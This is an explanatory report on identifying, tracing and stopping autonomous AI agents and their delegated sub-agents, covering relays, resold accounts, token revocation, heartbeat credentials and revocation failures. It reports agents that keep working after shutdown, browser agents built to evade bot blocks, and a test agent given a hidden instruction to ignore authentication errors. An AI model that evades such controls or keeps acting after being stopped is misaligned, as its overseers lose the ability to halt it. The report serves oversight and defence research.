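The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring identification. Since August 2026, Article 50 has required that people be told when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Chan and colleagues point out that people who know they are dealing with an AI system may still not know which one. The rule also covers only disclosure to people, so it doesn't require an agent to identify itself when it calls another company's model.

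Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the rules in five jurisdictions in April 2026 and found no federal AI identity law in the United States. Japan's AI law imposes no binding obligations, and China's labelling rules apply to AI-generated content. The EU is introducing digital identity wallets for citizens, not agents. None of the five had settled who is liable when an autonomous agent causes harm.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which apply to developers of the most advanced models, focus on published safety plans and incident reports. Neither law requires identifiers on agents' calls.

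Few agents identified themselves reliably at the end of 2025. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* summarises a review by Staufer and colleagues of public information about 30 prominent agents. Only one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically. Some browser agents were explicitly designed to get past systems that block bots. Their developers justified this by saying that the agents acted for users.

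Weaker forms of identification were also uncommon. Gizmodo reported that 21 of the 30 agents did not disclose to users or third parties that they were AI. Only seven published both a stable user-agent string, which is the label that identifies a program in a web request, and the IP addresses they used. Staufer said in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that there were no established standards for how agents should behave on the web.

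These figures may be too low. The researchers didn't test the agents, so they would have missed any that signed requests without documenting it, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. The figures are also almost a year old. But they mostly concern agents' dealings with websites, where even a valid signature may be too broad to use for shutting down a single agent. Under Cloudflare's scheme, the infrastructure or browsing platform that the agent uses signs the requests. A website can tell from the signature which platform sent a request, but it would need a further identifier to tell one user's session from another.

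## Does the link survive when a call is passed on?

In job 2 of the noon example, the battery agent sent its pricing question to a relay that uses one key for all its customers. The manufacturer knows which relay its agent used but may not know which provider ran the model, and that provider knows the relay but may not know the manufacturer exists. Only the relay deals with both, so finding the job depends on what the relay passes on and what it records.

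*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how such a relay works. The relay gives each customer its own credential. When a request arrives, the relay checks that credential, picks one of its accounts at a provider, attaches that account's key and sends the request on. It also records how much text the model processed, for billing. The relay may have several accounts at the same provider, so two requests from the battery agent could arrive there under different accounts.

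The agent's encrypted connection ends at the relay, so mutual TLS can't prove the agent's identity to the provider. A signature on the request would still work if the relay left the request unchanged. But Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *What the Middleman Delivers* that relays make some changes as part of normal service, such as converting requests from one provider's format to another's. The conversion would break the signature. The relay would then have to check the signature itself and pass on the agent's ID under its own name, and the provider would have to trust the relay. A delegation token issued for the relay has a similar problem, because it isn't valid at the provider.

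A relay may also answer from a cache of earlier responses, in which case no provider runs the model for that call and there is no job to find.

### User IDs that providers already accept

OpenAI and Anthropic already have an optional field where a customer can identify the user a request is for. This helps the provider act against one abusive user of an application without cutting off the others.

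| Field | Who fills it in | What the provider knows about the value | What the provider can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's `safety_identifier` | The customer | Only the string the customer chose | Block that identifier |
| Anthropic's `metadata.user_id` | The customer | Only the string the customer chose | Use it to help detect abuse |
| Anthropic's user profile ID | The customer, after registering the user or company with Anthropic | Details the customer supplied, which Anthropic does not verify | Attribute requests to the profile, and give it approvals or withdraw them |

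According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, OpenAI may currently block identifiers with suspicious biology or chemistry activity. A blocked identifier loses access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI cannot unblock it. OpenAI asks its customers to prevent the person behind a blocked identifier from returning under a new account. Identifiers don't carry over from one API or session to another, so the customer has to send the identifier each time.

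Anthropic's *Create a Message* asks for an opaque `user_id`, such as a random string or a hash, with no names or email addresses. Anthropic's *User Profiles* explains that a platform can also attach a profile's ID to ordinary requests and to batches. A profile is either `application`, for somebody who uses the platform's own product, or `passthrough`, for a company to which the platform resells access to Claude. If the relay in job 2 had registered the manufacturer as a `passthrough` company, Anthropic could have separated the manufacturer's requests from those of the relay's other customers. But Anthropic's *Create User Profile* makes the company's name optional, and a single profile for the manufacturer would not separate the battery agent's requests from those of the manufacturer's approved agents.

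A company could put an agent's ID in one of these fields. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* lets an application send a session ID for users who haven't logged in, and a session is close to what Chan and colleagues mean by an instance. The manufacturer could send `8f41c2` as the safety identifier, and OpenAI could then block only that instance. The lack of an unblocking procedure would hardly matter, because a stopped instance wouldn't need access again.

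However, this would weaken the field's original purpose, because an abusive user could get a clean identifier by starting another session. A provider that wanted to handle both problems would need one field for the user and another for the agent. The values also aren't signed, so anyone with the API key could send `8f41c2`, and a provider that acted on the string might stop the wrong job.

OpenAI can also connect some calls without a label from the customer. Its *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that looks for agents misinterpreting their instructions. The system can recognise later parts of a conversation if the requests use certain features of OpenAI's newer Responses API, such as saving the model's reasoning between calls. It doesn't cover requests in the Chat Completions format, so a relay that converted requests to that format would remove this link. The system also connects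 calls only within a single conversation, and an agent may have dozens under way.

### A routing service that pools its customers

Routing services differ in how much of the customer's identifier reaches the provider. In *User Tracking*, OpenRouter tells customers to send a stable identifier for each user. If a provider requires a user identity, OpenRouter mixes this identifier into a hash and sends only the hash. Requests without an identifier share one identity for the customer's whole account, so a provider that blocks one user may block everyone else on that account.

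This protects privacy much as giving each provider a different identifier does, except that the relay does the calculation. If the manufacturer had labelled the pricing question `8f41c2`, the provider could still group that instance's requests, but a search for `8f41c2` would find nothing. The manufacturer would need OpenRouter to tell it which string the provider had received.

Vercel, which also routes requests to many providers, passes the customer's string on instead. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, OpenAI's models receive it as `safety_identifier` and Anthropic's as `metadata.user_id`. If the first provider fails, Vercel sends the same string to the next one it tries. At 12:01 the manufacturer could therefore give every likely provider the string `8f41c2` without first asking Vercel where the question went. In one request format, Vercel cuts strings off after 64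 characters, so a long agent identifier could lose its end, which is usually the part that distinguishes one instance from another.

With either service, the manufacturer can still recover the link by telling the relay which account sent the question and when. The relay looks up the request in its own records, finds which provider it used, and gives that provider the request ID. This works only if the relay keeps those records and has a person or program ready to answer. OpenRouter lets organisations register their users' identifiers and later deactivate them, but deactivating an identifier doesn't block its requests. If an engineer deactivated `8f41c2` at 12:01, the administrative record would change, but later requests with that identifier would not be blocked.

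### An application built on another company's model

Suppose the agent had sent its pricing question to a market research application built on a provider's model. The provider would see the application's account and perhaps an identifier for the user.

One question from the agent might become a dozen model calls, for example to plan a search, read the results and check the answer. Only the developer knows that these calls belong together and who asked the question. If the agent had logged in as Priya, even the developer's records would name Priya instead of the agent.

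Chan and colleagues call this a chain of deployers, in which one company runs a system for another, which modifies it and offers it to users. They leave most of the problem for later work but note that the first company would probably need the second one's help to get an ID to the user. Tracing the battery agent requires the same cooperation in the other direction, because the developer has to pass the agent's ID to the provider.

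Some APIs have no field for an identifier. In a feature request on Google's AI developer forum, a developer whose customers talk to Google's Gemini model from their phones complained that Google could act only against the whole project, so one abusive user put the application's API key at risk. The developer asked for a field like OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

If the developer logs which calls it made for each question, the manufacturer should be able to ask the developer to stop the calls made for the agent. The developer can then stop them itself or give the provider their request IDs. But some calls may serve several customers at once. If the application were summarising a market report for the battery agent and ten other users, the developer would have to cancel the agent's question and leave the shared summary running.

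### Several agents behind one key

Many companies act as their own relay by sending all their employees' and agents' model calls through an internal gateway, which holds the API key so that nobody else needs it. In *Forward user identity to upstream providers for per-user cost attribution*, matifali described the result for AI Bridge, a gateway that companies use with programming agents such as Claude Code. To the provider, all the requests appeared to come from a single API key. A large customer wanted to see each person's costs on the provider's side, but AI Bridge didn't pass on users' identities, even though it had already checked them.

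The same fix would work for agents. The gateway could check each agent's own credential and write the agent's ID into the request, replacing any ID the agent had put there itself. Otherwise, an agent could use another agent's ID. The provider would still have to trust the company's gateway, but the company has no reason to mislead a provider about its own runaway agent.

Without the fix, the link may still exist in the company's logs. AWS, which offers several developers' models through its Bedrock service, lets customers tag each call with details such as the team and the task. The tags go into the customer's own logs, but only if the customer has switched logging on. A company that had done this and tagged every call with an agent ID could look up the battery agent's calls at 12:01 and give AWS their times and request IDs.

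These should be the easiest relayed calls to trace, because the information linking each call to its agent never leaves the company. Tracing is harder if each agent has its own copy of the shared key and calls the provider directly, because no gateway keeps a common log and the agent's own record may disappear when its process ends.

### Resold accounts

A reseller opens accounts with a provider and sells access to other people, often against the provider's rules. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) attributes this market partly to regional restrictions on access and to prices that can be too high for students and individual researchers. Many customers may therefore have ordinary reasons for using a reseller, though the same services can also hide criminals.

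The provider sees accounts whose registered owners aren't the people using them, and it may not see the users' IP addresses either. *Free tokens for sale*, a report by Okta, which sells login systems, notes that resellers who don't forward the original IP address hide the customer's identity. Some resellers also connect to routing services, which adds another company to the chain.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detailed published figures. Anthropic said in February that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The companies had bought access from commercial resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies'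 requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

None of these accounts carried an identifier that named its real user, yet Anthropic says it attributed each campaign to a particular company with high confidence. It used several kinds of evidence:

- Accounts shared IP addresses and other infrastructure, and in DeepSeek's case payment methods.
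- DeepSeek's accounts sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times.
- Details attached to requests led to particular DeepSeek researchers, and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.
- The timing of MiniMax's requests fitted its public product plans.
- In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their own platforms.

So a provider can sometimes reconstruct a link that a relay has deliberately removed. But this worked on campaigns of 150,000 to 13 million exchanges, where repetition revealed the accounts. Anthropic points out that one such prompt may look harmless on its own. A single pricing question from the battery agent would not form a pattern. The method would also find a whole customer or campaign more easily than one running copy of an agent.

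Asking each party in turn is least likely to work here. The provider can ask the account's registered owner, but that person may not exist. The reseller probably knows which customer paid for the question, but answering would mean admitting it broke the provider's rules and losing the accounts. The manufacturer could ask the reseller to stop the job, but would have to rely on the reseller to say whether it had stopped.

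Okta reports that in April 2026 Anthropic said it would require some new customers to show a government ID and take a live selfie. Such checks make it harder to open 20,000 accounts in invented names and might reduce the number of false accounts, but the provider can't tell from them whose requests later go through a genuine account.

### When the relay is wrong about the model

Even a cooperative customer may send its stop order to the wrong company. Wu and colleagues tested whether 20 relays that advertised GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both were serving those models. Ten relays charged less than the official price, and the other ten charged the same or more. They asked each relay factual questions that the advertised models usually answer correctly and cheaper models often miss, then compared its answers with those from the official API.

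They found differences at seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the ten others. One explanation is that some relays had quietly used a different model. If the relay in job 2 had done so, the manufacturer might ask OpenAI to find a job that was running on another company's machines.

The test can't confirm that explanation, because a relay that changed the instructions or reused old answers could produce the same result. The sample was also small and not random, and when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 combinations of relay and model had gained or lost a flag. The customer can't settle the question either, because it can't see what a relay sends on. If several relays handle a request, the customer may be able to tell from the answer that something is wrong, but not which relay caused it.

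The study also gives reason to doubt that relays would reliably pass on an agent's ID. In the first round, four relays returned requests to use tools even though the researchers had disabled them, but none did so in the second. For identical requests, five relays reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did. An investigator trying to match one of these relays' bills to the provider's records by token count would find different totals.

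Wu and colleagues mention technical remedies that depend on the provider or the relay. A provider could sign its response, including details of how it ran the job. If the relay had to return this signed response to the customer, the manufacturer would know which provider to contact, though for a short call the signature might not arrive until the work was over. A relay could also run its forwarding software in a protected part of a computer and give customers an attestation of that software. The manufacturer could then check, before sending anything, that the relay used software known to preserve agent IDs.

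### Connections that no relay records

Some links are missing because no company between the agent and the model ever had them. Chan and colleagues concede one such gap in their design for instance IDs. A user can run their own system, C, that sends requests to instance A at one provider and instance B at another, then combines the answers. If a provider ran C, it could give C an ID with links to A and B. But when the user runs C, each provider sees an ordinary session and cannot detect C.

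Many agents are built like C. The battery agent might ask A to estimate the price of lithium and B to estimate shipping costs, then add the two. If A's provider stopped its half of the work, it would have no reason to tell B's provider. Asking each provider in turn fails too, because the only list of both instances was in C, which the engineer has ended. The list would survive only if C had already copied it to a separate store.

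An agent also breaks the link between two sessions whenever it copies one model's answer into a request to another model, because the copied text carries no ID. The same thing happens when a user pastes an old conversation into a new chat. An honest agent's program could attach an ID to the new request, but nothing in the text would force it to.

Chan and colleagues suggest that a deployer could hide its ID in the output as a watermark. In text, the watermark would be a statistical pattern in the choice of words. If the second provider knew how to read the first one's watermark, it could recover the link from the pasted text. It is unclear how well such marks survive deliberate attempts to remove them, and an agent that summarised the answer before passing it on might destroy the pattern by accident.

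An agent can also act under a borrowed ID. Chan and colleagues expect the risk to an ID's reputation to discourage lending, but that risk matters only if the ID is hard to replace. A reseller in effect lends its accounts to thousands of strangers and replaces the ones that providers ban. Signatures don't prevent willing lending, because the owner has the key and can sign the borrower's requests. The provider would then receive a valid signature that identifies the owner's agent instead of the borrower's.

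### A chain with a plain key in the middle

A delegation chain can be complete up to one company and then stop. Sweeney (2026) raised this with the IETF engineers planning the AUDIT group, using the example of a shopper who authorises an agent to buy from many online shops. Some of the shops have no OAuth server and recognise a customer only by a session cookie, a string that the browser stores after login. These shops can tell that the customer is logged in, but not that the customer has delegated the purchase to an agent. Sweeney, who is building a product for such cases, wanted guidance on these gaps and a receipt that would describe the action itself and work whether or not the shop used OAuth.

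Kühlewind replied the next day that joining chains of authorisation was outside the group's scope. Kühlewind added that the auditing architecture should also apply to methods other than OAuth, and that nothing in the charter prevented that.

Most calls to models have this gap, since an API key is the normal way to pay for them. Even if the manufacturer had a signed chain from Priya to the battery agent to the relay, the relay would still call the provider with its own key. The receipt Sweeney asked for would help investigators connect the two halves of the chain. The relay would sign a statement that it had received the question from `8f41c2` and sent it on as a particular request to a particular provider. The provider wouldn't have to change how it checks keys, but the receipt would only be useful at 12:01 if the relay issued it as soon as it forwarded the question.

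### How telephone companies trace relayed calls

Telephone companies faced a similar problem earlier. A phone call may cross several companies' networks, and fraudsters learned to display false numbers. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required large phone companies to adopt a system called STIR/SHAKEN in the parts of their networks that use internet technology by the end of June 2021.

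The company where the call starts attaches a signed token. It contains the two telephone numbers, the time and one of three levels of "attestation", which in this system is a statement about the caller and not about software:

- **A (full):** the company knows the customer and has established that the customer may use the number.
- **B (partial):** the company knows the customer, but not whether the customer may use the number.
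- **C (gateway):** the company knows only where the call entered its network, for example from a phone company abroad.

The token also contains an origination ID. Other companies can't read anything from this string, but the company that signed the token can use it to look up a customer or a gateway.

Model relays could adopt the same levels. The relay in job 2 would give an A if it had checked the battery agent's own signature, a B if it knew the request came from the manufacturer but not which agent sent it, and a C if the request came from another relay. The provider would at least know how much to rely on the ID. An origination ID would let the provider ask the relay about one job without learning the manufacturer's name.

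Signatures are also easily lost in the telephone system. Older network equipment can't carry the token, so a call that crosses it usually arrives unsigned, even if the rest of the route is modern. A relay that forwards model requests but drops fields it doesn't recognise would lose signatures in the same way.

Investigators can trace a phone call even if it carries no signature. The Industry Traceback Group, which a trade association runs and the FCC has designated for this work, starts with the company that delivered the call and asks which company handed it over. It repeats the question with each earlier company until it reaches the source. FCC rules give each company 24 hours to answer. The group carries out thousands of traces a year, a tiny number compared with the illegal calls Americans receive, but one trace can reveal the source of a campaign that made millions of calls.

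This procedure works because phone companies have to take part. They must register with the FCC, and other companies must refuse calls that come directly from an unregistered company. Model relays have no such register. A provider could create something similar by contract, for example by serving relays only if they name their customers and answer questions about them, but resellers with false accounts would never sign.

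Regulation would not remove some other differences. A telephone call remains one call, whereas a relay can rewrite a model request, split it into several, answer it from a cache or send it to a different model. An A-level signature authenticates the number but not the person speaking, so a company whose hundred employees share one switchboard number has the same problem as a company with a shared API key.

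The biggest difference is how soon the answer is needed. If each company used its full 24 hours, a trace through three of them would take three days, while a batch at Anthropic expires after one day. Telephone investigators can wait, because the call they are tracing has nearly always ended and they want to prevent the next one. The manufacturer needs an answer while the model is still working. For job 2, the relay would therefore have to look up the request and pass it on automatically.

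## Does shutting down the agent stop the work it delegated?

Suppose every link in the trace holds. In job 3 of the noon example, the provider has stored the battery agent's identifier next to each filing, and the company knows which provider to contact. The sub-agent can still keep the provider's model busy after noon, because ending the work takes four separate events:

1. The agent stops. The engineer ends its process at 12:00.
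2. The credentials become invalid. At 12:01 the company's authorization server records that it has withdrawn the tokens of the battery agent and the sub-agent.
3. The provider learns of the withdrawal. Until then it accepts the sub-agent's token, which has an expiry time of 12:50.
4. The running work ends. The model stops computing, and no new request starts it again.

If the sub-agent runs on one of the company's own servers, the engineer can end its process too, and no new requests will follow. But stop buttons can fail even inside one company. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used frameworks for building agents, and none reliably prevented an action from taking effect after a run was paused, cancelled or timed out. If the sub-agent runs elsewhere, or the engineer can't find it, the company has to rely on the provider to refuse the sub-agent's requests.

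### How a provider learns that a token is no longer valid

The simplest way for the company to stop the work without sending a message is to use tokens that last only a few minutes, then refuse to issue new ones and wait for the old ones to expire. Kasselman and colleagues describe short-lived credentials with automatic renewal as an alternative to explicit revocation, and Asor recommends lifetimes of seconds to minutes for tokens at the end of a chain. However, a sub-agent with three hours of work has to renew its token dozens of times, and its work stalls if the issuer is unavailable.

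A provider can also ask the issuer about a token before accepting it. The answer is up to date, but asking slows down each call, so a busy provider might store each answer for a few minutes.

With a status list, the issuer publishes one signed file in which every token has a numbered entry. The provider downloads the file and looks up tokens in its own copy, so it doesn't have to ask about each one. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) defines the format, which was awaiting publication as an internet standard in November. According to the IETF's review of the draft, an issuer can set how many seconds a provider may use a copy before it should fetch a new one. Asor suggests that an issuer revoking a token could also revoke the entries of tokens derived from it. Asor leaves it to each provider's local policy whether to reject everything below a revoked token, so two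 providers could treat the same sub-agent differently.

The issuer can notify providers of a revocation instead of waiting for them to check. The OpenID Foundation (2025), which develops login standards, approved final versions of three specifications for this in September 2025. One, the Shared Signals Framework, covers how one system sends signed security events to another. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines particular events, intended for "human or robotic users". Kasselman and colleagues would let any participant subscribe to such events, including the service that runs a model. A subscriber that learns of a revocation must stop using any stored token or decision that is no longer valid. Providers must subscribe before an emergency, because the issuer can't notify a provider it doesn't know about.

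*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) describes a broader order. A security tool sends one request to an authorization server, which revokes all of a user's tokens and makes the user log in again before it issues more. In job 3 the user is Priya, so the order would also stop Priya's approved agents and log Priya out. That might be right if a thief had Priya's password, but it is excessive for one runaway research task. The draft expired in August 2026 and had no formal standing at the IETF.

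### Tokens that the company never issued

These methods work best when the authorization server issued every token. If the battery agent narrowed its own token offline and gave the result to the sub-agent, the server has no record of the new token, so it can't add the token to a status list or name it in a security event.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, calls revocation in such systems "largely unsolved". A user can revoke the main agent's access, but there is no clear and immediate way to extend that revocation to a chain of offline tokens, which their holders may have passed on again.

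The company can still revoke the first token in the chain, which it did issue. This stops the sub-agent only if the provider checks the status of the first token as well as the last. With Asor's format, the provider can check both because the sub-agent sends the whole chain. The provider still has to fetch a recent status list, though, so offline checking saves a call to the issuer but means the provider learns about revocations later.

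Revoking only the sub-agent's token leaves the battery agent's broader token valid, because narrowing a token doesn't cancel the original. Anyone who has the broader token and the key it is bound to can keep using it. The company therefore needs to revoke the battery agent's token and every token derived from it.

Since a revocation may arrive late, the OpenID Foundation's paper recommends limiting how many operations a credential allows, as well as how long it lasts. A token for 50 filings would let the sub-agent make at most 50, even if nobody revoked it. Such limits matter because agents work quickly. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) calculates that a sixty-second delay, hardly noticeable with a human user, could allow an agent to make about 6,000 unauthorised calls. But as with AIP's budgets, a limit on each token doesn't limit the total across tokens unless somebody keeps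 count.

### How long the sub-agent can continue

Three quantities determine how long job 3 can continue after the company withdraws the token:

- *d* is the time a notice takes to travel from one party to the next.
- *c* is the longest a party relies on a stored answer before it looks for a new one.
- *r* is the time that the request already running still needs.

Suppose the notice travels down a chain. The company's server informs the server of the business that hosts the sub-agent. That server informs the provider's authorization server, which informs the machine that accepts requests. At each hop, the notice takes *d* to arrive, and the recipient may use its stored answer for another *c* before it acts and passes the notice on. The last machine might accept a filing just before it acts, and the model then needs *r* to finish. With *n* equal hops, all the work ends within

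n(d + c) + r

If the machine that accepts requests checks directly with the company's server instead, there is only one hop, and the work ends within

d + c + r

If nobody checks, the provider can accept new work until the token expires. For a new one-hour token, this can take up to 60 minutes plus *r*. The sub-agent got its token at 11:50, so the token has 49 minutes left when the company acts at 12:01.

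The table assumes a delivery time of half a minute, a storage time of five minutes, and one filing from the sub-agent every ten seconds.

| Arrangement | Longest time until all work ends | Latest new filing | Filings sent after 12:01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice passes down three hops | 16.5 minutes + r | About 12:17 | Up to 99 |
| Provider checks directly with the company | 5.5 minutes + r | About 12:06 | Up to 33 |
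| Nobody checks | 49 minutes + r | 12:50 | Up to 294 |

These are worst cases, since a stored answer will usually be partway through its lifetime when the notice arrives. Most of the delay comes from stored answers. If every party discarded them as soon as it received a notice, as Kasselman and colleagues require, *c* would fall to zero. Three hops would then take 1.5 minutes plus *r*, and a direct notice would take half a minute plus *r*.

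Token renewal can make the last row much worse. If the sub-agent renews its token at 12:49 for another hour, it can keep sending filings until 13:49, and then renew again. Expiry limits the work only if the issuer refuses to renew the token, which requires knowing that the sub-agent depends on an agent that has stopped. If tokens last five minutes and the issuer stops renewing them at 12:01, the last one expires by 12:06. This is about as fast as a direct check and requires no message to the provider.

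None of these arrangements shortens *r*. It may be a few seconds for one filing, but a batch submitted to Anthropic can take up to 24 hours. If the sub-agent had submitted all its filings as one batch at 11:55, the provider would have checked the token when it accepted the batch, and the model might still read every filing even if the token were withdrawn at 12:01. The 11-minute difference between the first two rows would then hardly matter.

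The company would have to cancel the batch with a separate request. If only the sub-agent's token could authorize that request, the company couldn't cancel the batch after withdrawing the token. The company therefore needs a second credential with permission to cancel, kept somewhere the agent can't reach.

### Credentials that lapse when the parent goes silent

All the methods so far require somebody to act after the agent stops. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, proposes credentials that stop working unless the parent agent keeps confirming that it is running. The confirmation is a short signed message called a heartbeat. With the recommended settings, it works like this:

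1. Every ten seconds, the parent signs a heartbeat containing the number of the current ten-second period, and sends it to its sub-agents.
2. When a sub-agent contacts a service, the service sends it a random number. The sub-agent signs this number together with the latest heartbeat, using its own key.
3. The service checks both signatures, confirms that the heartbeat came from the right parent, and uses its own clock to check that the heartbeat is recent enough.

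The service needs the parent's public key in advance, but it doesn't have to contact the parent or any central server during the check. Once the parent stops, the sub-agent can't create new heartbeats, because it doesn't have the parent's private key.

The longest time a sub-agent can continue to authenticate is

W + Δh + ε

where *W* is the maximum age of a heartbeat, Δ*h* is the interval between heartbeats, and ε is the difference between the two clocks. The interval appears because the service counts age in whole periods, so a heartbeat can last almost one period longer than *W*. With a maximum age of 30 seconds, an interval of ten seconds and accurate clocks, the limit is 40 seconds. In job 3, the sub-agent would lose access by about 12:00:40, before the company had even sent its first notice.

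Deochake measured 39.2 seconds with these settings. The paper calls this a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, but that compares it with a one-hour token that nobody revokes or checks. The improvement over a five-minute certificate is about sevenfold.

In a more realistic test, five agents using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini made repeated tool calls, and Deochake killed the agent that had started them. With ordinary OAuth tokens, the five made 175 more calls in the 45 seconds that Deochake watched, and their tokens were still valid for almost another hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 more calls in 12 seconds and none after that. In another test, an agent received a hidden instruction to ignore authentication errors and continue. It tried ten more times, but the service refused every call. Heartbeats therefore don't depend on the sub-agent's cooperation, whereas a stop message works only if the sub-agent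 obeys it.

The design also worked in a hierarchy of 49 agents with four levels. When Deochake killed the agent at the top, the other 48 lost access within 16 seconds. However, the published check covers only the heartbeat of the immediate parent, so the shutdown reaches lower agents only if each agent in between stops sending heartbeats when its own parent does. An attacker who controlled one of those agents and its signing key could presumably keep the agents below it running.

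Heartbeats have other weaknesses. Someone who stole the parent's signing key could produce them indefinitely, so Deochake recommends keeping the key in protected hardware. A parent can prepare heartbeats in advance for a planned disconnection, but the sub-agents can then use them after the parent stops. And a malfunctioning parent keeps sending heartbeats until somebody notices and shuts it down.

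A service can also wrongly refuse a sub-agent whose parent is still running, because it can't distinguish a parent that has shut down from a broken connection. In a simulation where 10% of heartbeats were lost, services wrongly refused 0.15% of legitimate attempts. Sending each heartbeat by two routes reduced this to 0.01%. A longer outage would stop all the sub-agents' new calls, which conflicts with the reason customers use background jobs.

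Deochake's check applies when a sub-agent authenticates, so it doesn't shorten *r*. To shorten it, a provider could require a recent heartbeat every minute while a long job runs and stop the model if none arrives. The customer could choose this when submitting the job, accepting that a network fault might waste an hour of paid work.

### A notice that arrives but changes nothing

The timing formulas assume that every hop works. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, October 2026) tests what happens when a hop fails. It studies gateways, programs that stand in front of tools and decide whether to let an agent's calls through. Each gateway stores the agent's permissions, so a revocation has to reach every gateway.

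The researchers divide a revocation into six stages:

1. The issuer records it.
2. The sender puts a notice in its queue.
3. The recipient acknowledges the notice.
4. The recipient checks and stores the notice.
5. Every gateway starts refusing calls and confirms this with a receipt.
6. No forbidden action takes effect during a set period of observation.

Liu, Yu and Zhang built a test system on 16 rented cloud machines, with Keycloak, an open-source login system, as the issuer. Keycloak sent each revocation to two receivers, A and B, and each passed it to four gateways. Each of the test agent's 225 calls would create a file or add a row to a database. The researchers then blocked the connection from receiver B to its gateways and left everything else working.

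Receiver B acknowledged and stored every revocation, so Keycloak recorded a successful delivery. But B's gateways never received the revocations, so they allowed all 112 calls assigned to them, and every call created its file or row. This happened in all 30 rounds, and again in 30 rounds on a second set of machines. When the connection between B and its gateways worked, the gateways refused all 225 calls.

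The figure of 112 out of 225 (49.8%) follows from the design, which gave B's gateways 112 of the calls, so it doesn't estimate how often revocations fail. The useful result is that the sender could not detect the failure. Keycloak can also let receivers collect notices themselves, but this didn't provide a backup because Keycloak no longer treated an acknowledged notice as pending.

A second experiment used an agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and chose its own actions. The researchers gave it ten file and database tasks and revoked its access after its first call. When the revocation reached the gateways, the agent tried 31 more calls across 20 runs, and all failed. When the revocation reached only the receivers, the agent made 344 more calls across 20 runs and caused 145 changes to files and databases, even though it completed only four of 60 task attempts overall.

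The experiments involved tools rather than model providers, but a provider may be organised in much the same way, with one system that receives security notices and many machines that accept requests. At 12:02, the provider in job 3 could truthfully confirm that it had received the company's notice while some of its machines were still accepting filings.

One remedy is to give gateways a separate route for collecting notices they missed. The researchers simulated this with 1,000 gateways, 20% of which didn't receive the original notice. On average, each gateway wrongly allowed 0.9 calls with the extra route, compared with 50.5 when gateways only checked a log periodically. But the extra route required more messages. When half the gateways missed the original notice, the number of messages exceeded the limit the researchers had set beforehand.

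### What withdrawing a credential cannot stop or undo

Withdrawing a credential works well against a program that needs a new answer from a provider at every step. Some malware, for example, carries a model provider's API key to request commands from a model while it runs. When the provider withdraws the key, the next request from every copy fails, even if nobody knows where the copies are. But the malware keeps running on the infected machines, and a copy with a second key can keep making requests.

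Similarly, the sub-agent in job 3 can't have more filings summarised by this provider without a valid token, but it can still use the summaries it already has or call another provider with a different credential. If one of its tools has queued an email, the email may go out after the token is gone. Zhou and Zhang point out that stored results can outlast the permission to read their source, and that a failed acknowledgement can leave it unclear whether a message was delivered. A program that tries again might then send the message twice.

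Revocation also does not undo what has already happened. The suppliers have read the battery agent's emails, and the provider has charged for the summaries.

The OpenID Foundation's paper also distinguishes revoking an agent's access from removing its identity. An agent whose tokens no longer work may still have a registered account and be on other companies' lists of permitted users. Somebody could later use that registration to get new tokens. The paper recommends deleting the agent from the central login system, notifying every connected company, and transferring or shutting down anything the agent owned.

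### Stopping work that other agents still need

When an agent stops, a company could automatically revoke the access of every agent below it. *xChk* (2026) describes a system in use that does this. When somebody deletes a parent agent, the software follows the recorded links to its descendants and revokes their API keys. This is fast and simple, and it works well if each sub-agent has only one parent.

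Now suppose the approved pricing agent also uses the sub-agent that reads filings. Revoking the sub-agent would interrupt approved work. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose revoking a single hand-over instead of an agent. They treat the agents and hand-overs as a network *G*, and define reach(*G*) as all the agents that can trace their authority back to a trusted starting point. If a company withdraws the hand-over *e*, the agents that should lose their authority are

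reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

These are the agents that had authority before the withdrawal and no longer have any route to it. If the battery agent's hand-over were withdrawn, the shared sub-agent could continue because it would still have a route through the pricing agent.

Liu, Yu and Jiang replayed 500 recorded runs of workflows built with LangGraph, a popular agent framework. In 320 cases, their method preserved a shared agent that still had another valid parent, whereas revoking everything below the withdrawn hand-over would have stopped it.

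The rule also covers agents that a search of the manufacturer's own records might miss. If the sub-agent had started another agent at a different company, the manufacturer might find and stop only the sub-agent. The network would show that both agents had lost their only route to authority.

Software that handles several revocations at once has to remove all the revoked hand-overs before it looks for remaining routes. If the company stopped the battery agent and the pricing agent together, their shared sub-agent should stop too. But software that checked each hand-over separately would find a route through the other agent each time and leave the sub-agent running.

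If a shared sub-agent keeps its permission after one of the agents using it is shut down, the operator still has to decide which work it may finish. Suppose the battery agent is shut down while the sub-agent has 200 filings queued for the battery agent and 50 for the pricing agent. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, argue that leaving the sub-agent alone in such a case could let it continue the stopped agent's work under another agent's authority. They would let a task continue only if it has its own valid permission that doesn't depend on the stopped agent, and would require a record of the switch to that permission. Under this rule, the sub-agent would drop the battery agent's 200 filings and keep the pricing agent's 50.

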